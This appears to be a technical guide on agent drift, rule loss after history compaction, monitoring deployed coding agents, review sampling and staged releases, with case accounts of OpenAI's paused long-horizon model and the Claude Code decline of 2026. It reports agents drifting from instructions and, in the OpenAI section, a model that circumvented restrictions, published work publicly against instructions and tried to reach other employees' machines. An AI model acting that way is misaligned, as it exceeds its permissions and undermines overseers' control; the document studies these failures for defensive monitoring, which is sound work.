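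Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tried to separate the two effects by having four models from 2024 manage a simulated share portfolio. The agent's goal was to minimise carbon emissions, but it had instructions to pursue profit for up to 64 trading quarters before returning to that goal. They calculated a drift score by comparing the share of the budget that the agent invested in line with its goal against the same share in a run without the profit phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero in all 240 runs, even after more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters.

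Arike and colleagues then replaced the profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower in almost every case, so distance from the instructions explained little of it. When they replaced the agent's replies with random text, drift rose with the number of such replies. Copying therefore seems to matter more than distance, but most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant. Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

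Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test with newer models. Over 30 steps of news and messages arguing against the goal, every model except GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift. The newer models did worse when they took over from a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a longer version with a change of goal.

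Most of the models that failed the longer version had identified the right goal and bought the right new shares, but didn't sell the wrong ones they already held. Arike and colleagues had also found more drift through inaction than through action, so a monitor that checks only an agent's actions can miss much of the drift. The takeover result suggests a risk for teams that switch models mid-session, since the new model may pick up the old one's habits from the transcript.

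### Rules lost when the harness compresses the history

When the history grows too long, many harnesses have a model summarise the older messages and replace them with the summary. Engineers call this compaction. The summary is meant to let the work continue, so it tends to keep the state of the task and leave out standing rules that don't matter at that moment.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) used nine tasks to measure how often agents break rules after compaction. In one, a rule forbids sending email outside the company, and a later request asks the agent to send a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checks the address in the agent's tool call. Seven models attempted each task three times, and none broke a rule while it was still in the history. After one compaction, they broke the rules in 30% of attempts, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When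 never given a rule, they took the forbidden action in 47% of attempts, so one compaction removed nearly two-thirds of the rules' effect.

Whether a model broke the rule depended almost entirely on whether the rule survived in the summary. Across five of the models, Chen found no violations in the 90 attempts where it survived, and violations in 38% of the 315 where it didn't. (Some of these attempts included text planted to make the summary omit the rule.) A direct test on GLM-5.1 provides stronger evidence. The model broke the rule in 60% of attempts when Chen removed it from the summary, and in none when he put it back. GLM-5.1 had done well earlier because it wrote good summaries. When it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rule 53% of the time.

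Compaction mostly weakened compliance with rules that a company makes for itself, such as a spending limit. It raised violations of those rules by 50 percentage points but raised violations of common safety norms, such as not reading out a secret key, by only 6, because models often follow those norms without being told to. A team that tests only for leaked secrets would miss most of the problem. Repeated compaction raised violations further, to 78% after four rounds.

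Chen set tight limits on the length of the summaries, which probably raised these figures. The violation rate was 7% with a 300-word limit and 28% with a 15-word limit. But the failure also appeared with LangMem, a published tool for summarising agents' histories, where DeepSeek broke the rules in 19 of 20 attempts.

Rules in the system prompt were safe in Chen's tests because the harness doesn't compress that prompt. Some harnesses, such as OpenCode, put AGENTS.md there. Rules that the user types during the session don't have this protection, and neither does the agent's own reasoning, which a fault in Claude Code deleted from some sessions in spring 2026.

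### Competing goals in the code

An agent can also abandon a rule that is still in its context. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in OpenCode, with ten runs per model and twelve consecutive coding tasks in each run. An instruction in AGENTS.md favoured one value, while code comments contained arguments for the opposite one.

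In a payment service, the agent was told to rely on a stored login check for speed, while the comments urged it to check again for security. GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, but by the ninth task it broke the instruction in every run. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke it. When the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed, GPT-5 mini drifted far less.

This drift is hard for a monitor to catch because GPT-5 mini passed every early check and changed later. The change can't be attributed to session length alone, since the agent also encountered more comments as it worked. Some violations also increased without any comments. Saebo and colleagues suspect that those were failures of ability, because an LLM judge looking for deliberate violations didn't find them.

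### Whether drift keeps growing

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a stable level. At each turn they compared the probabilities that a model gave to possible next tokens with those of GPT-4.1, which had the original goal in view. Their measure, *D*, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ. They then fitted the change from one turn to the next:

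D(t+1) − D(t) = a + bD(t) + noise.

If *b* is negative, *D* tends to fall after high values and settles around −*a*/*b*. For the small model LLaMA 3.1 8B, this level was 20.4, and it dropped to 17.6 when the user's goal was restated at turns 4 and 7.

This is weak evidence about long sessions. The conversations lasted only about ten turns, and in a series that short, even a value that wanders at random tends to produce a negative *b*. The models were small and played customers instead of doing an agent's work. A high *D* can mean only that a model words things differently from GPT-4.1.

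In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied much longer histories, from 57 real Claude Code and Codex sessions. At intervals they copied the conversation, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was, and then discarded the copy. A model that says in a new chat that it has no preferences might answer "Python" after hours of coding. An LLM judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how well it kept the assistant's usual manner. They compared these scores with scores obtained after meaningless text of the same length.

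The change appeared within the first tenth of the sessions and shrank slightly afterwards. On average, 169 compactions made almost no difference to it. The size of the change is uncertain because judges from different model families disagreed even on whether the average score had gone up or down. It also varies widely between models. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly shifted at all.

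Ding and colleagues measured agents' manner, which may have little to do with whether they obey rules. A summary can preserve an agent's tone and still omit its spending limit, so their result on compaction doesn't contradict Chen's. How drift develops probably depends on its cause. A change of tone can appear early and stay, the loss of a rule at a compaction takes effect suddenly, and pressure from the code can build up task by task, so no single limit on session length would guard against all three.

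### The Agent Stability Index

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes a single score for drift in systems of several agents, the Agent Stability Index. It combines twelve measures, each scaled from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. The index averages the three measures in each group and then weights the groups:

| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of answers to equivalent requests; similarity of reasoning; accuracy of stated confidence |
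| Tool use | 0.25 | Choice of tools; order of calls; values passed to them |
| Coordination | 0.25 | Agreement between agents; messages needed to hand over work; keeping to assigned roles |
| Behavioural limits | 0.20 | Variation in answer length; new kinds of error; how often people step in |

The first 20 interactions are the baseline. The index covers a window of the latest 50 interactions and signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

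Rath reports that drift began after a median of 73 interactions, with the middle half of cases between 52 and 114, and attributes a fall in task success from 87% to 51% to drift. These figures come from 847 simulated workflows, not observed agents, and follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they give a team no reason to end its sessions before the 73rd step. Rath also uses inconsistent thresholds for drift, with 0.85 for the median and 0.70 for the comparison of success rates.

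The index could hide a serious fault. If one measure falls from 1 to 0 and the other eleven stay perfect, the index loses at most 0.10. For example, an agent that suddenly needed a person to step in on every task would still score about 0.93. Several of the measures would be more useful on separate charts, although a change in tool use may only mean the agent has moved from writing code to testing it.

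### Measuring drift in a live session

A team can build a more direct check in four steps.

1. **Turn each constraint into a rule that a program can check.** Saebo and colleagues searched the agent's code for fixed text such as `anonymize=True`, which they found more reliable than an LLM judge. For the website, the team can reuse the login task's assertion about `make test`. The program should count every occasion when the rule applied as well as every violation. Otherwise the count will rise simply because the agent has done more work.

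2. **Probe the agent at fixed intervals,** for instance every 50 steps and after each compaction. Ding and colleagues' method of questioning a copy leaves the real session undisturbed. Asking which command the agent must run before reporting is easy, but Menon's results show that a model can know its goal and still not follow it. It is better to give the copy a small repair in a sandbox and see whether it runs the tests. Each probe resends the history, so ten probes of a 100,000-token session use a million input tokens.

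3. **Compare the agent's actions with its plan.** The plan can list the current repair, the files it should affect and the steps it requires. The harness then looks for edits to other files and for steps that are overdue. Some departures are sensible, as when the agent discovers that a fault lies elsewhere, so a mismatch should prompt a review by a person or an evaluator agent and not stop the run.

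4. **Plot violations against session length.** For each stretch of the session, the team divides the violations by the occasions when the rule applied, and combines the results of many sessions.

After a compaction, the harness can also search the summary for the rule. Chen's keyword search agreed with an LLM judge 83% of the time, which is good enough for deciding when to run an extra probe.

These steps miss any drift that nobody wrote a rule for. Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, propose a measure that needs no rules, based on how much each message still helps predict the next one. They haven't yet tested how often it raises false alarms or how quickly it detects a fault.

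### Telling drift from harder work

Violations can also rise late in a session because the later repairs are harder. To separate this effect from drift, a team can save the website's code before each repair and give the same repair to a new agent with the full instructions and an empty history. The figures below are invented and assume four sessions of 150 repairs each.

| Repairs | Violations in the long sessions | Violations in fresh sessions | Difference |
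|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 4 of 200 (2%) | 4 of 200 (2%) | 0 points |
| 51–100 | 12 of 200 (6%) | 6 of 200 (3%) | 3 points |
| 101–150 | 24 of 200 (12%) | 8 of 200 (4%) | 8 points |

In the long sessions, violations rose by 10 percentage points between the first and last thirds. Harder work accounts for 2 of those points, because violations rose by that much in the fresh sessions too. The other 8 points are drift. If both columns had risen to 12%, the team should have looked for the cause in the repairs.

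If the 200 occasions in each cell were independent, chance would produce a gap of 8 points less than 1% of the time, but they aren't independent. If compaction removed the rule from one session, that session could account for 20 of the 24 violations, so the team should look at each session separately before trusting the total.

The comparison works better for violations than for repair quality, because a new agent lacks what the old one has learned about the website. Ding and colleagues found that models filled in their next tool call more accurately when they had the real history of the same task.

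To help find the cause, the team also copies some of the late sessions, restates the rule in each copy and lets the agent continue. If violations stay at 12%, the agent is failing to follow a rule that is in its context, and more reminders are unlikely to help.

### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated reminders | Up to 30% less divergence in Dongre and colleagues' short conversations | A few dozen tokens each |
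| Restoring rules after each compaction | Violations fell from 30% to 0% in Chen's tests | About 47 tokens each time |
| Enforcing rules in the harness | No direct comparison, but it doesn't rely on the model's memory | Writing and maintaining each check |
| Progress files | Anthropic's account of its own practice | Writing and rereading the files |
| Fresh contexts | Anthropic's account; indirect support from Menon's takeover test | Lost knowledge of the task |
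| Checkpoints | Anthropic's account | Storage, and work lost when going back |

Restoring rules has the best evidence relative to the effort it takes. The harness keeps the exact text of each rule outside the history and inserts it again after every compaction. This didn't make the agents too cautious, since they completed 99% of permitted requests, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the ordinary history. The method can't preserve an understanding that was never written down.

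It also wouldn't have helped in Saebo's experiment, where the instruction stayed in the system prompt throughout. When an agent considers a rule but decides that something else matters more, the harness has to enforce the rule, for example by rejecting a report of a finished repair that lacks a test run. More forceful wording may also help. Arike and colleagues significantly reduced drift under pressure by telling the agent that it had only one goal and should ignore the competing one.

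Ding and colleagues restored the assistant's usual manner with a general reminder, an inserted exchange of about 78 tokens. On output formats, however, an unrelated exchange with the same structure worked just as well, so much of the effect may have come from the interruption itself rather than the reminder's content.

Progress files let an agent start again without losing its place. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares the problem to engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. A third party's summary with the same title reports that Anthropic saw agents try to build everything at once and run out of context halfway, later agents see the existing work and declare the project finished, and agents mark features as complete without testing them properly.

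Anthropic's solution uses two agents. According to the notes in *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, the first writes a progress file, a list of more than 200 features and a script that starts the development environment, and saves the initial state in git. The second, a coding agent, begins each session by reading the progress file and the git log. It builds one feature, tests it in a browser, commits the code and marks the feature as passing. That mark is the only part of the list it may change. The list is in JSON because agents are less likely to make stray edits to JSON than to ordinary text.

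Starting each session with a fresh context removes examples that the agent might imitate. It can also remove rules, as compaction does, unless the harness reloads them from a file. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the company used fresh contexts to address Sonnet 4.5's tendency to wrap up early. Harnesses can also slow the growth of the history. A talk published by the conference AI Engineer (2026) recommends running a series of tool calls in code and returning only the relevant result to the model.

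Checkpoints limit the damage from drift. Because the coding agent commits after every feature, a team that finds violations from repair 90 onwards can return to the code from after repair 89. It should then start a new session, because the old session's history still contains the violations. Restoring earlier code can't undo an action outside the code, such as an email already sent, so rules about those actions need a check before the agent acts.

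## Monitoring deployed agents and deciding what people review

Test suites and probes check for failures that a team has already thought of. Users make requests that the suite doesn't cover, and the team has to learn about new failures from complaints or session records. Suppose the agent that repaired the login is now a product, and its customers run 10,000 sessions a day on their own websites. Nobody can read them all, so the team has to decide what a program checks in every session, what a model checks in some of them, and what people review.

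### What to record from each session

The record should start with the versions of the model, system prompt, settings and harness, since without them the team can't match a change in behaviour to a release. For each step, it should list the tool, the time, the duration and whether the call succeeded. It should also include every approval, rejection and interruption by the user, and how the session ended.

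A team can keep much of this without storing private text. For example, SyFI TraceLab is a public collection of Claude Code and Codex sessions hosted at the University of Washington. It includes the model, token counts, tool names, timing and message sizes for each step, but leaves out prompts, replies, commands, file contents and file paths. It uses random IDs for users and sessions. By July 2026 it held 8,058 sessions from 52 users.

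A team can use records like these to count how many files an agent reads and edits, but not to check whether it read a file before editing it, because the paths have been removed. To make this check possible, the team could replace each path with a code that stays the same throughout a session. Detecting actions outside the assigned scope requires the real paths and commands, so it is best to run that check on the customer's machine and send back only the result.

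The interruption rate also depends on the unit of counting. In TraceLab's data, Claude made 6.4 tool calls per user request and Codex made 11.9. If users of both interrupted one request in a hundred, the rate per 1,000 tool calls would be 1.6 for Claude and 0.8 for Codex. A team that switched from Claude to Codex could see its rate per tool call nearly halve even though its users interrupted the same share of requests.

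### Measures that can move before users complain

| Measure | What may have gone wrong | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer files read per edit | The agent changes code without checking what depends on it | More work on new files, where there is little to read |
| More interruptions by users | The agent makes more visible mistakes | Users have become more experienced |
| More repeated edits to one file | The agent is guessing | The user is refining a page in small steps |
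| More abandoned tasks | Users give up | Users got what they needed, or went to lunch |
| More actions outside the assigned scope | The agent ignores its limits | The fault was in a file that the request didn't mention |

*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) reports that the first measure fell from 6.6 to 2.0 in one user's audit of Claude Code sessions from early 2026.

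A change in the mix of users can shift the interruption rate substantially. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. If a product stops gaining new users, its interruption rate could therefore rise for months with no change in the agent. Users also interrupt for different reasons. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help.

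Abandoned tasks are hard to define. In TraceLab's Claude sessions, users typically took two minutes to send their next message, but one wait in ten lasted longer than 15 minutes. A rule that counted a task as abandoned after 15 minutes of silence would often be wrong, because an average session has about nine requests and therefore eight chances for a long pause. It is safer to wait a day and then check whether the user kept the agent's changes.

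The team can rule out most harmless explanations for a change in behavior by comparing two versions in the same week, on the same kind of task, among users with similar experience. If the new version reads fewer files per edit in every group, a change in the mix of work probably isn't the reason.

### From a record to a correction

Suppose the live agent starts reporting repairs as finished without running the tests. The team could catch and correct this in five steps:

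1. A program applies fixed rules to every session. The assertion from the login task, which looks for a successful `make test` after the last edit, can run on live logs for almost nothing.
2. An LLM judge reads a sample, partly random and partly from sessions that the rules flagged.
3. An alert goes to a named person when a rate crosses its threshold. It lists the versions affected and links to a few example sessions.
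4. That person reads the sessions and decides whether the agent made a mistake, the user asked for what happened, or the judge raised a false alarm.
5. If the fault arrived with a release, the team rolls the release back. In either case it turns the failure into a new test.

The judge can catch faults that nobody wrote a rule for. But Hafez and colleagues point out that it can miss a fault when an answer looks plausible even though the information it should have used never reached the model.

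Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example of the second step. A model re-graded sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. It scored each one from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and gave a second score for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The second score is needed because deleting those rows is a serious fault if the agent decided to do it but routine work if the user requested it. Since every session had already been flagged, the results can't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

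For the last step, Morris suggests giving agents operational data and user logs from production and having them recommend changes to the harness. People would review each recommendation at first, and later let some with good scores for risk and benefit go through automatically. This could shorten the correction delay considerably, but a wrong diagnosis would change the agent for every user. Automatic changes should therefore go through the same test suite and staged release as any other change.

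### How many sessions to review

If a behaviour occurs in a fraction *p* of sessions, the chance that *n* randomly chosen sessions all lack it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, that has to be 5% or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

For a behaviour that occurs in 1 of 1,000 sessions, *n* is 2,995. Reviewing 300 sessions would give a 26% chance of seeing it, and reviewing 1,000 would give a 63% chance.

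The same formula shows what a team can conclude from a review that finds no bad sessions. After 3,000 clean sessions, the team can be 95% confident that the true rate of bad sessions is below about 1 in 1,000. After 300, the rate could still be 1 in 100, which for this product would mean a hundred bad sessions a day.

A single sighting is often too little to act on, because the reviewer can't tell a one-off from a pattern. A 95% chance of at least three sightings takes about 6,300 sessions. The reviewer can also miss the behaviour. If an LLM judge recognises it in 80% of the sessions where it occurs, a 95% chance of at least one sighting takes about 3,750 sessions instead of 3,000.

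A person reading 3,000 sessions at five minutes each would need 250 hours. Rules that flag sessions for review can greatly reduce this. Suppose a rule flags 2% of sessions, and those include half of the sessions with the fault. Of 100,000 sessions, 100 would have the fault, and 50 of those would be among the 2,000 flagged. Since 1 in 40 flagged sessions would have the fault, a person could read about 120 of them in ten hours and have the same 95% chance of seeing it.

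The team still needs a random sample, because the rule misses the other half of the occurrences and an unexpected kind of fault might never trigger it. The sample should also cover many customers. If 3,000 sessions come from ten customers and the fault depends on how each customer's website is built, the team has effectively examined only ten cases.

### The size and duration of a staged release

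In a staged release, the number of sessions on the new version is the total sessions per day times the share of users on that version times the number of days. The team needs 3,000 sessions on the new version to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1 in 1,000 sessions. The last column below assumes the team takes two more days to confirm the fault and roll back.

| Share of users | Sessions a day | Days to reach 3,000 | Further faulty sessions before rollback |
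|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 30 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 500 | 6 | 1 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 3 | 2 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.6 | 10 |

In each row, about three users encounter the fault by the time the release reaches 3,000 sessions, so a small share mostly delays detection when a fault is rare. For common faults, it protects many people. At a 1% share, a fault in 1 of 20 sessions would probably show up within the first day, after harming about five sessions. At 50%, it would harm 250 that day.

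This is a reason to release in steps. Running the new version on 1% of sessions for one day gives 100 sessions, enough to reveal a fault that affects 3% of them. Running it on 10% for the next three days is enough to reveal a fault that affects 0.1%. These figures apply only if every session is checked. If only an LLM judge can detect the fault, and it checks a tenth of the sessions, each stage has to last ten times as long.

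Some faults take time to appear, however many users take part. A one-day stage can't include a three-day session, and it may miss problems that appear only when a user returns to an old session. Codebase drift takes even longer to show.

Detecting a change in a common behaviour takes fewer sessions than detecting one in a rare behaviour. With the method used earlier for pass rates, detecting a rise in interruptions from 5% to 6% of turns takes about 8,100 turns on each version. At nine turns per session, that is about 900 sessions per version, although the real number is higher because one impatient user can account for many interruptions.

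The team should choose the first users at random, because volunteers tend to differ from everyone else. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that developers at a mid-sized software company who adopted AI tools early had already been producing nearly two standard deviations more code changes than their colleagues. If volunteers test the new version while everyone else keeps the old one, the comparison will reflect differences between the users as well as between the versions of the agent.

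### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the limited, monitored internal use of a model trained to work alone for very long periods. During this use, OpenAI found behavior that its existing evaluations hadn't captured. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but the new one often kept trying to get past it.

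In one case, the model had instructions to report its results only on the company's internal chat, but it published them in a public code repository. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other people had already seen the work and built on it, so closing it couldn't undo the disclosure. In another case, each of the model's steps could look acceptable alone, although nobody would have approved the combined result, and controls that judge one action at a time are weak against this.

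OpenAI paused access and turned the observed failures into new evaluations. It also trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, which its models had been getting worse at doing. A new monitor examines the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the work continue. OpenAI also made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

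Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low severity. In one missed case, the model tried to connect to other employees' machines without a good reason. Access had been back for several weeks when OpenAI published its account, and the company had seen no serious circumvention.

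This is good evidence that limited use reveals failures that tests miss. The evidence that the new monitor works is weaker. A replay doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour, and OpenAI doesn't give a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or the number of sessions since access returned. By the arithmetic above, several weeks with 300 sessions and no faults would rule out only faults more common than 1 in 100. The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been tuning it to interrupt less. Each adjustment could make the monitor miss more, so the replay needs repeating after every one.

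### What people catch when they approve each action

OpenAI's monitor leaves the decision to the user, so it depends on the user paying attention. Anthropic's studies of Claude Code suggest that users quickly stop paying attention.

By default, the product long asked users to approve each action, though they could turn this off. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, so Anthropic concludes that experienced users haven't necessarily given up oversight but now watch for moments when they need to step in.

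That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence for it. Users who turn approvals off can no longer stop a mistake by refusing an action, so they have to interrupt instead. Interruptions would therefore rise even if people were paying less attention overall. Some of the shift may also come from users changing a default they never liked.

The later Anthropic study tested attention directly. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through, each was asked to approve a clearly dangerous command, which would never actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's automatic check, a model that reviews each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands.

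The check also blocked 137 of the 143 commands that testers refused, and another 800 that testers approved. Asking for a person's approval on top of the check would therefore have caught only 6 more commands, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic used this study to justify making the automatic check the default in its own product. The testers also worked in a test environment rather than on code they cared about, so real users might do better. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests for approval wear people out, but notes that the check still missed 11% of the commands. He wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider safety claims.

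Users do pay attention to some questions. They approved 97% of requests for a single action but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Most single actions are harmless, so a high approval rate is partly to be expected. But plans also come up rarely and cover the whole task, and the user knows what the result should be. People seem to be better at judging plans than at spotting one bad command among fifty good ones.

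### Code review when output doubles

He and colleagues studied code review at the same software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes). In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company reached it in ten months. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, though not all of the growth was due to AI. In the study's preferred model, which compares colleagues in the same month, adopting and using AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5.

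The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written comment by a person | 39% | 21% |
| A review by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew faster than their share of the total. If that share rose from 11% to 32% while the total tripled, the number rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout and handled the extra work by approving more of them without comment.

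*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports a similar pattern in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code submitted by the typical regular contributor rose by 183%. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate on changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% on the rest. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on 2.8 times as much code, the rate would have fallen to about 35%. Both studies are therefore consistent with people having a roughly fixed capacity for careful review and now spreading it over more code.

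Other open-source projects may do less review to begin with. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests a person wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors who owned little of the code got such pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

It is less clear that the thinner review did damage. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that developers merged stayed about the same, as did the share they later reverted. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, but needed no more rounds of revision. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. Developers also revert a change only if somebody notices a problem, and fewer people are now looking. Full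 review can miss problems too. Anthropic reports that one of the faults behind the decline of Claude Code in spring 2026 passed several human and automated reviews.

### Earned trust or lost oversight

When people review an agent's work less, the drop reflects earned trust if they have stopped checking the work that has proved reliable. Anthropic has some evidence of this among its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and interventions may also have fallen because users missed more mistakes.

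On Anthropic's public service for developers, people appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. If trust followed reliability, we would expect people to supervise the harder work more. Anthropic suggests two likely reasons why they don't. Approving every step takes too much effort when there are many steps, and complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who trust the agent to work more independently. Anthropic can't tell how much each reason contributes, because it can't measure users' experience on this service.

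I think little oversight is lost when people stop approving every agent action, provided an automatic check takes over, because people who approve dozens of actions in a row catch very few of the bad ones. Giving up code review seems to lose more. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed less of the code because they couldn't keep up with the amount produced, and nobody had first shown that the unreviewed changes were safe.

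With limited attention, a team could reasonably have people review four things:

- **Plans for large tasks,** where users already reject a good share of what they see.
- **Actions that nobody can undo,** such as emailing a customer. Anthropic estimates that these are only 0.8% of tool calls, so asking about them alone would remove more than 99% of requests for approval.
- **Changes to critical code,** such as the login. According to Willison, the Claude Code team still reviews critical changes by hand and relies more on automated review for the outer layers of the product.
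- **A random sample of everything else,** including changes that the automatic reviewer has approved.

By checking a sample, the team can measure whether its trust in unreviewed changes is justified. If people carefully examine 300 of these changes and find no serious faults, the rate of serious faults is probably below 1%. If they find six, the rate is around 2%, and the team should restore human review in the areas where those faults occurred.

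A reviewer can approve a change without understanding it, so Bodkin and colleagues propose spot checks of people's understanding as well. In their comprehension audit, independent auditors pick a piece of work and ask those responsible to explain its design, behaviour and results without help from AI. At least one of them must be able to answer on every important point. A failed audit stops any release that depends on the work until the team has fixed the gap. Bodkin and colleagues designed the audit for AI laboratories and know of none that requires it. A smaller team could adapt the idea with little effort by choosing one merged change a week and asking the engineer who approved it to explain how it works.

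## How the Claude Code decline of March and April 2026 was found

In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had become careless and forgetful. Fortune (2026) reported that several had cancelled their subscriptions and that some felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the harness. The service that other companies' software uses to call the model directly was unaffected.

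| Change | In effect | Days | Anthropic's tests before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | 34 | Showed slightly worse results, which Anthropic accepted |
| Fault that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | 15 | Showed no problem |
| Limit on response length | 16 to 20 April | 4 | Showed no problem, but a broader set later showed a 3% fall |

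The lower effort affected people who kept the default setting, while the deleted reasoning affected people who returned to old sessions. For almost a week in mid-April, none of the three changes was in effect. Users therefore described different problems at different times. Anthropic began looking into the reports in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback.

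### A loss that Anthropic had measured

Claude can write out its reasoning before it answers or calls a tool. More reasoning generally gives better results, but it takes longer and uses more of the user's allowance. Claude Code controls how much Claude reasons by sending an effort level with each request. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, the default level was high, and some users found that the model occasionally reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen.

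In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic made it the default on 4 March and explained the change in a dialog box. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most people stayed on medium. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

The tests had detected the loss, but Anthropic misjudged how much it mattered. This mistake is easy to make when results are averaged. Suppose one task in ten is hard, and the pass rate on hard tasks falls from 60% to 40% while the rate on other tasks stays the same. The overall pass rate falls by only 2 percentage points, but a developer who does only hard tasks loses a third of their successes. These numbers are hypothetical because Anthropic hasn't published its own.

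The dialog box also didn't reach everyone. On Hacker News, one user told Boris Cherny (bcherny) of the Claude Code team that they hadn't known about the new default until output quality collapsed. They lost perhaps a day of work. The fact that most users stay on a default is therefore weak evidence that they prefer it.

### A fault that appeared only in resumed sessions

Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy of each conversation, called a cache, so that they process only the new part when Claude Code resends the history. They discard the copy after about an hour without activity, so the next message makes them process the whole conversation again. In a reply to the Hacker News user 6keZbCECT2uB, Cherny gave the extreme case of a 900,000-token session, where one message after a break could use up a significant share of a subscriber's allowance.

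Anthropic first tried advice on social media and a tip suggesting that users clear old conversations. It then experimented with removing parts of the history after a break, and removing old reasoning worked best. From 26 March, Claude Code was supposed to remove old reasoning once, when the user came back, and then let new reasoning build up as usual. Because of a bug, it also had the server discard all but the latest block of reasoning on every later request in that session. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step disappeared.

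In the login example, suppose the agent decides not to change a shared password function because a second page depends on it. The history would still show that the agent had opened the file, but not why it had left the file alone. The agent might then open it again, or make the edit it had rejected. Users reported this kind of forgetfulness and repetition, along with odd choices of tool. The change was meant to save tokens, but the repeated deletions also stopped the cache from working, and Anthropic believes this is why some users' allowances ran out unusually fast.

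The bug got past several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and the employees who used the product every day. Two unrelated changes made it hard to reproduce. One was an experiment with message queues that ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the version customers had. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week.

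Anthropic calls sessions left idle for more than an hour a corner case, but Willison (2026) writes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that he normally worked in them. He had 11 such sessions open at the time and estimated that he spent more time prompting in them than in new ones. Other users may work differently, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of sessions the bug affected.

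A short test of the harness's own code could have caught the bug without calling a model:

```
hold a conversation of five turns
move the clock forward 61 minutes
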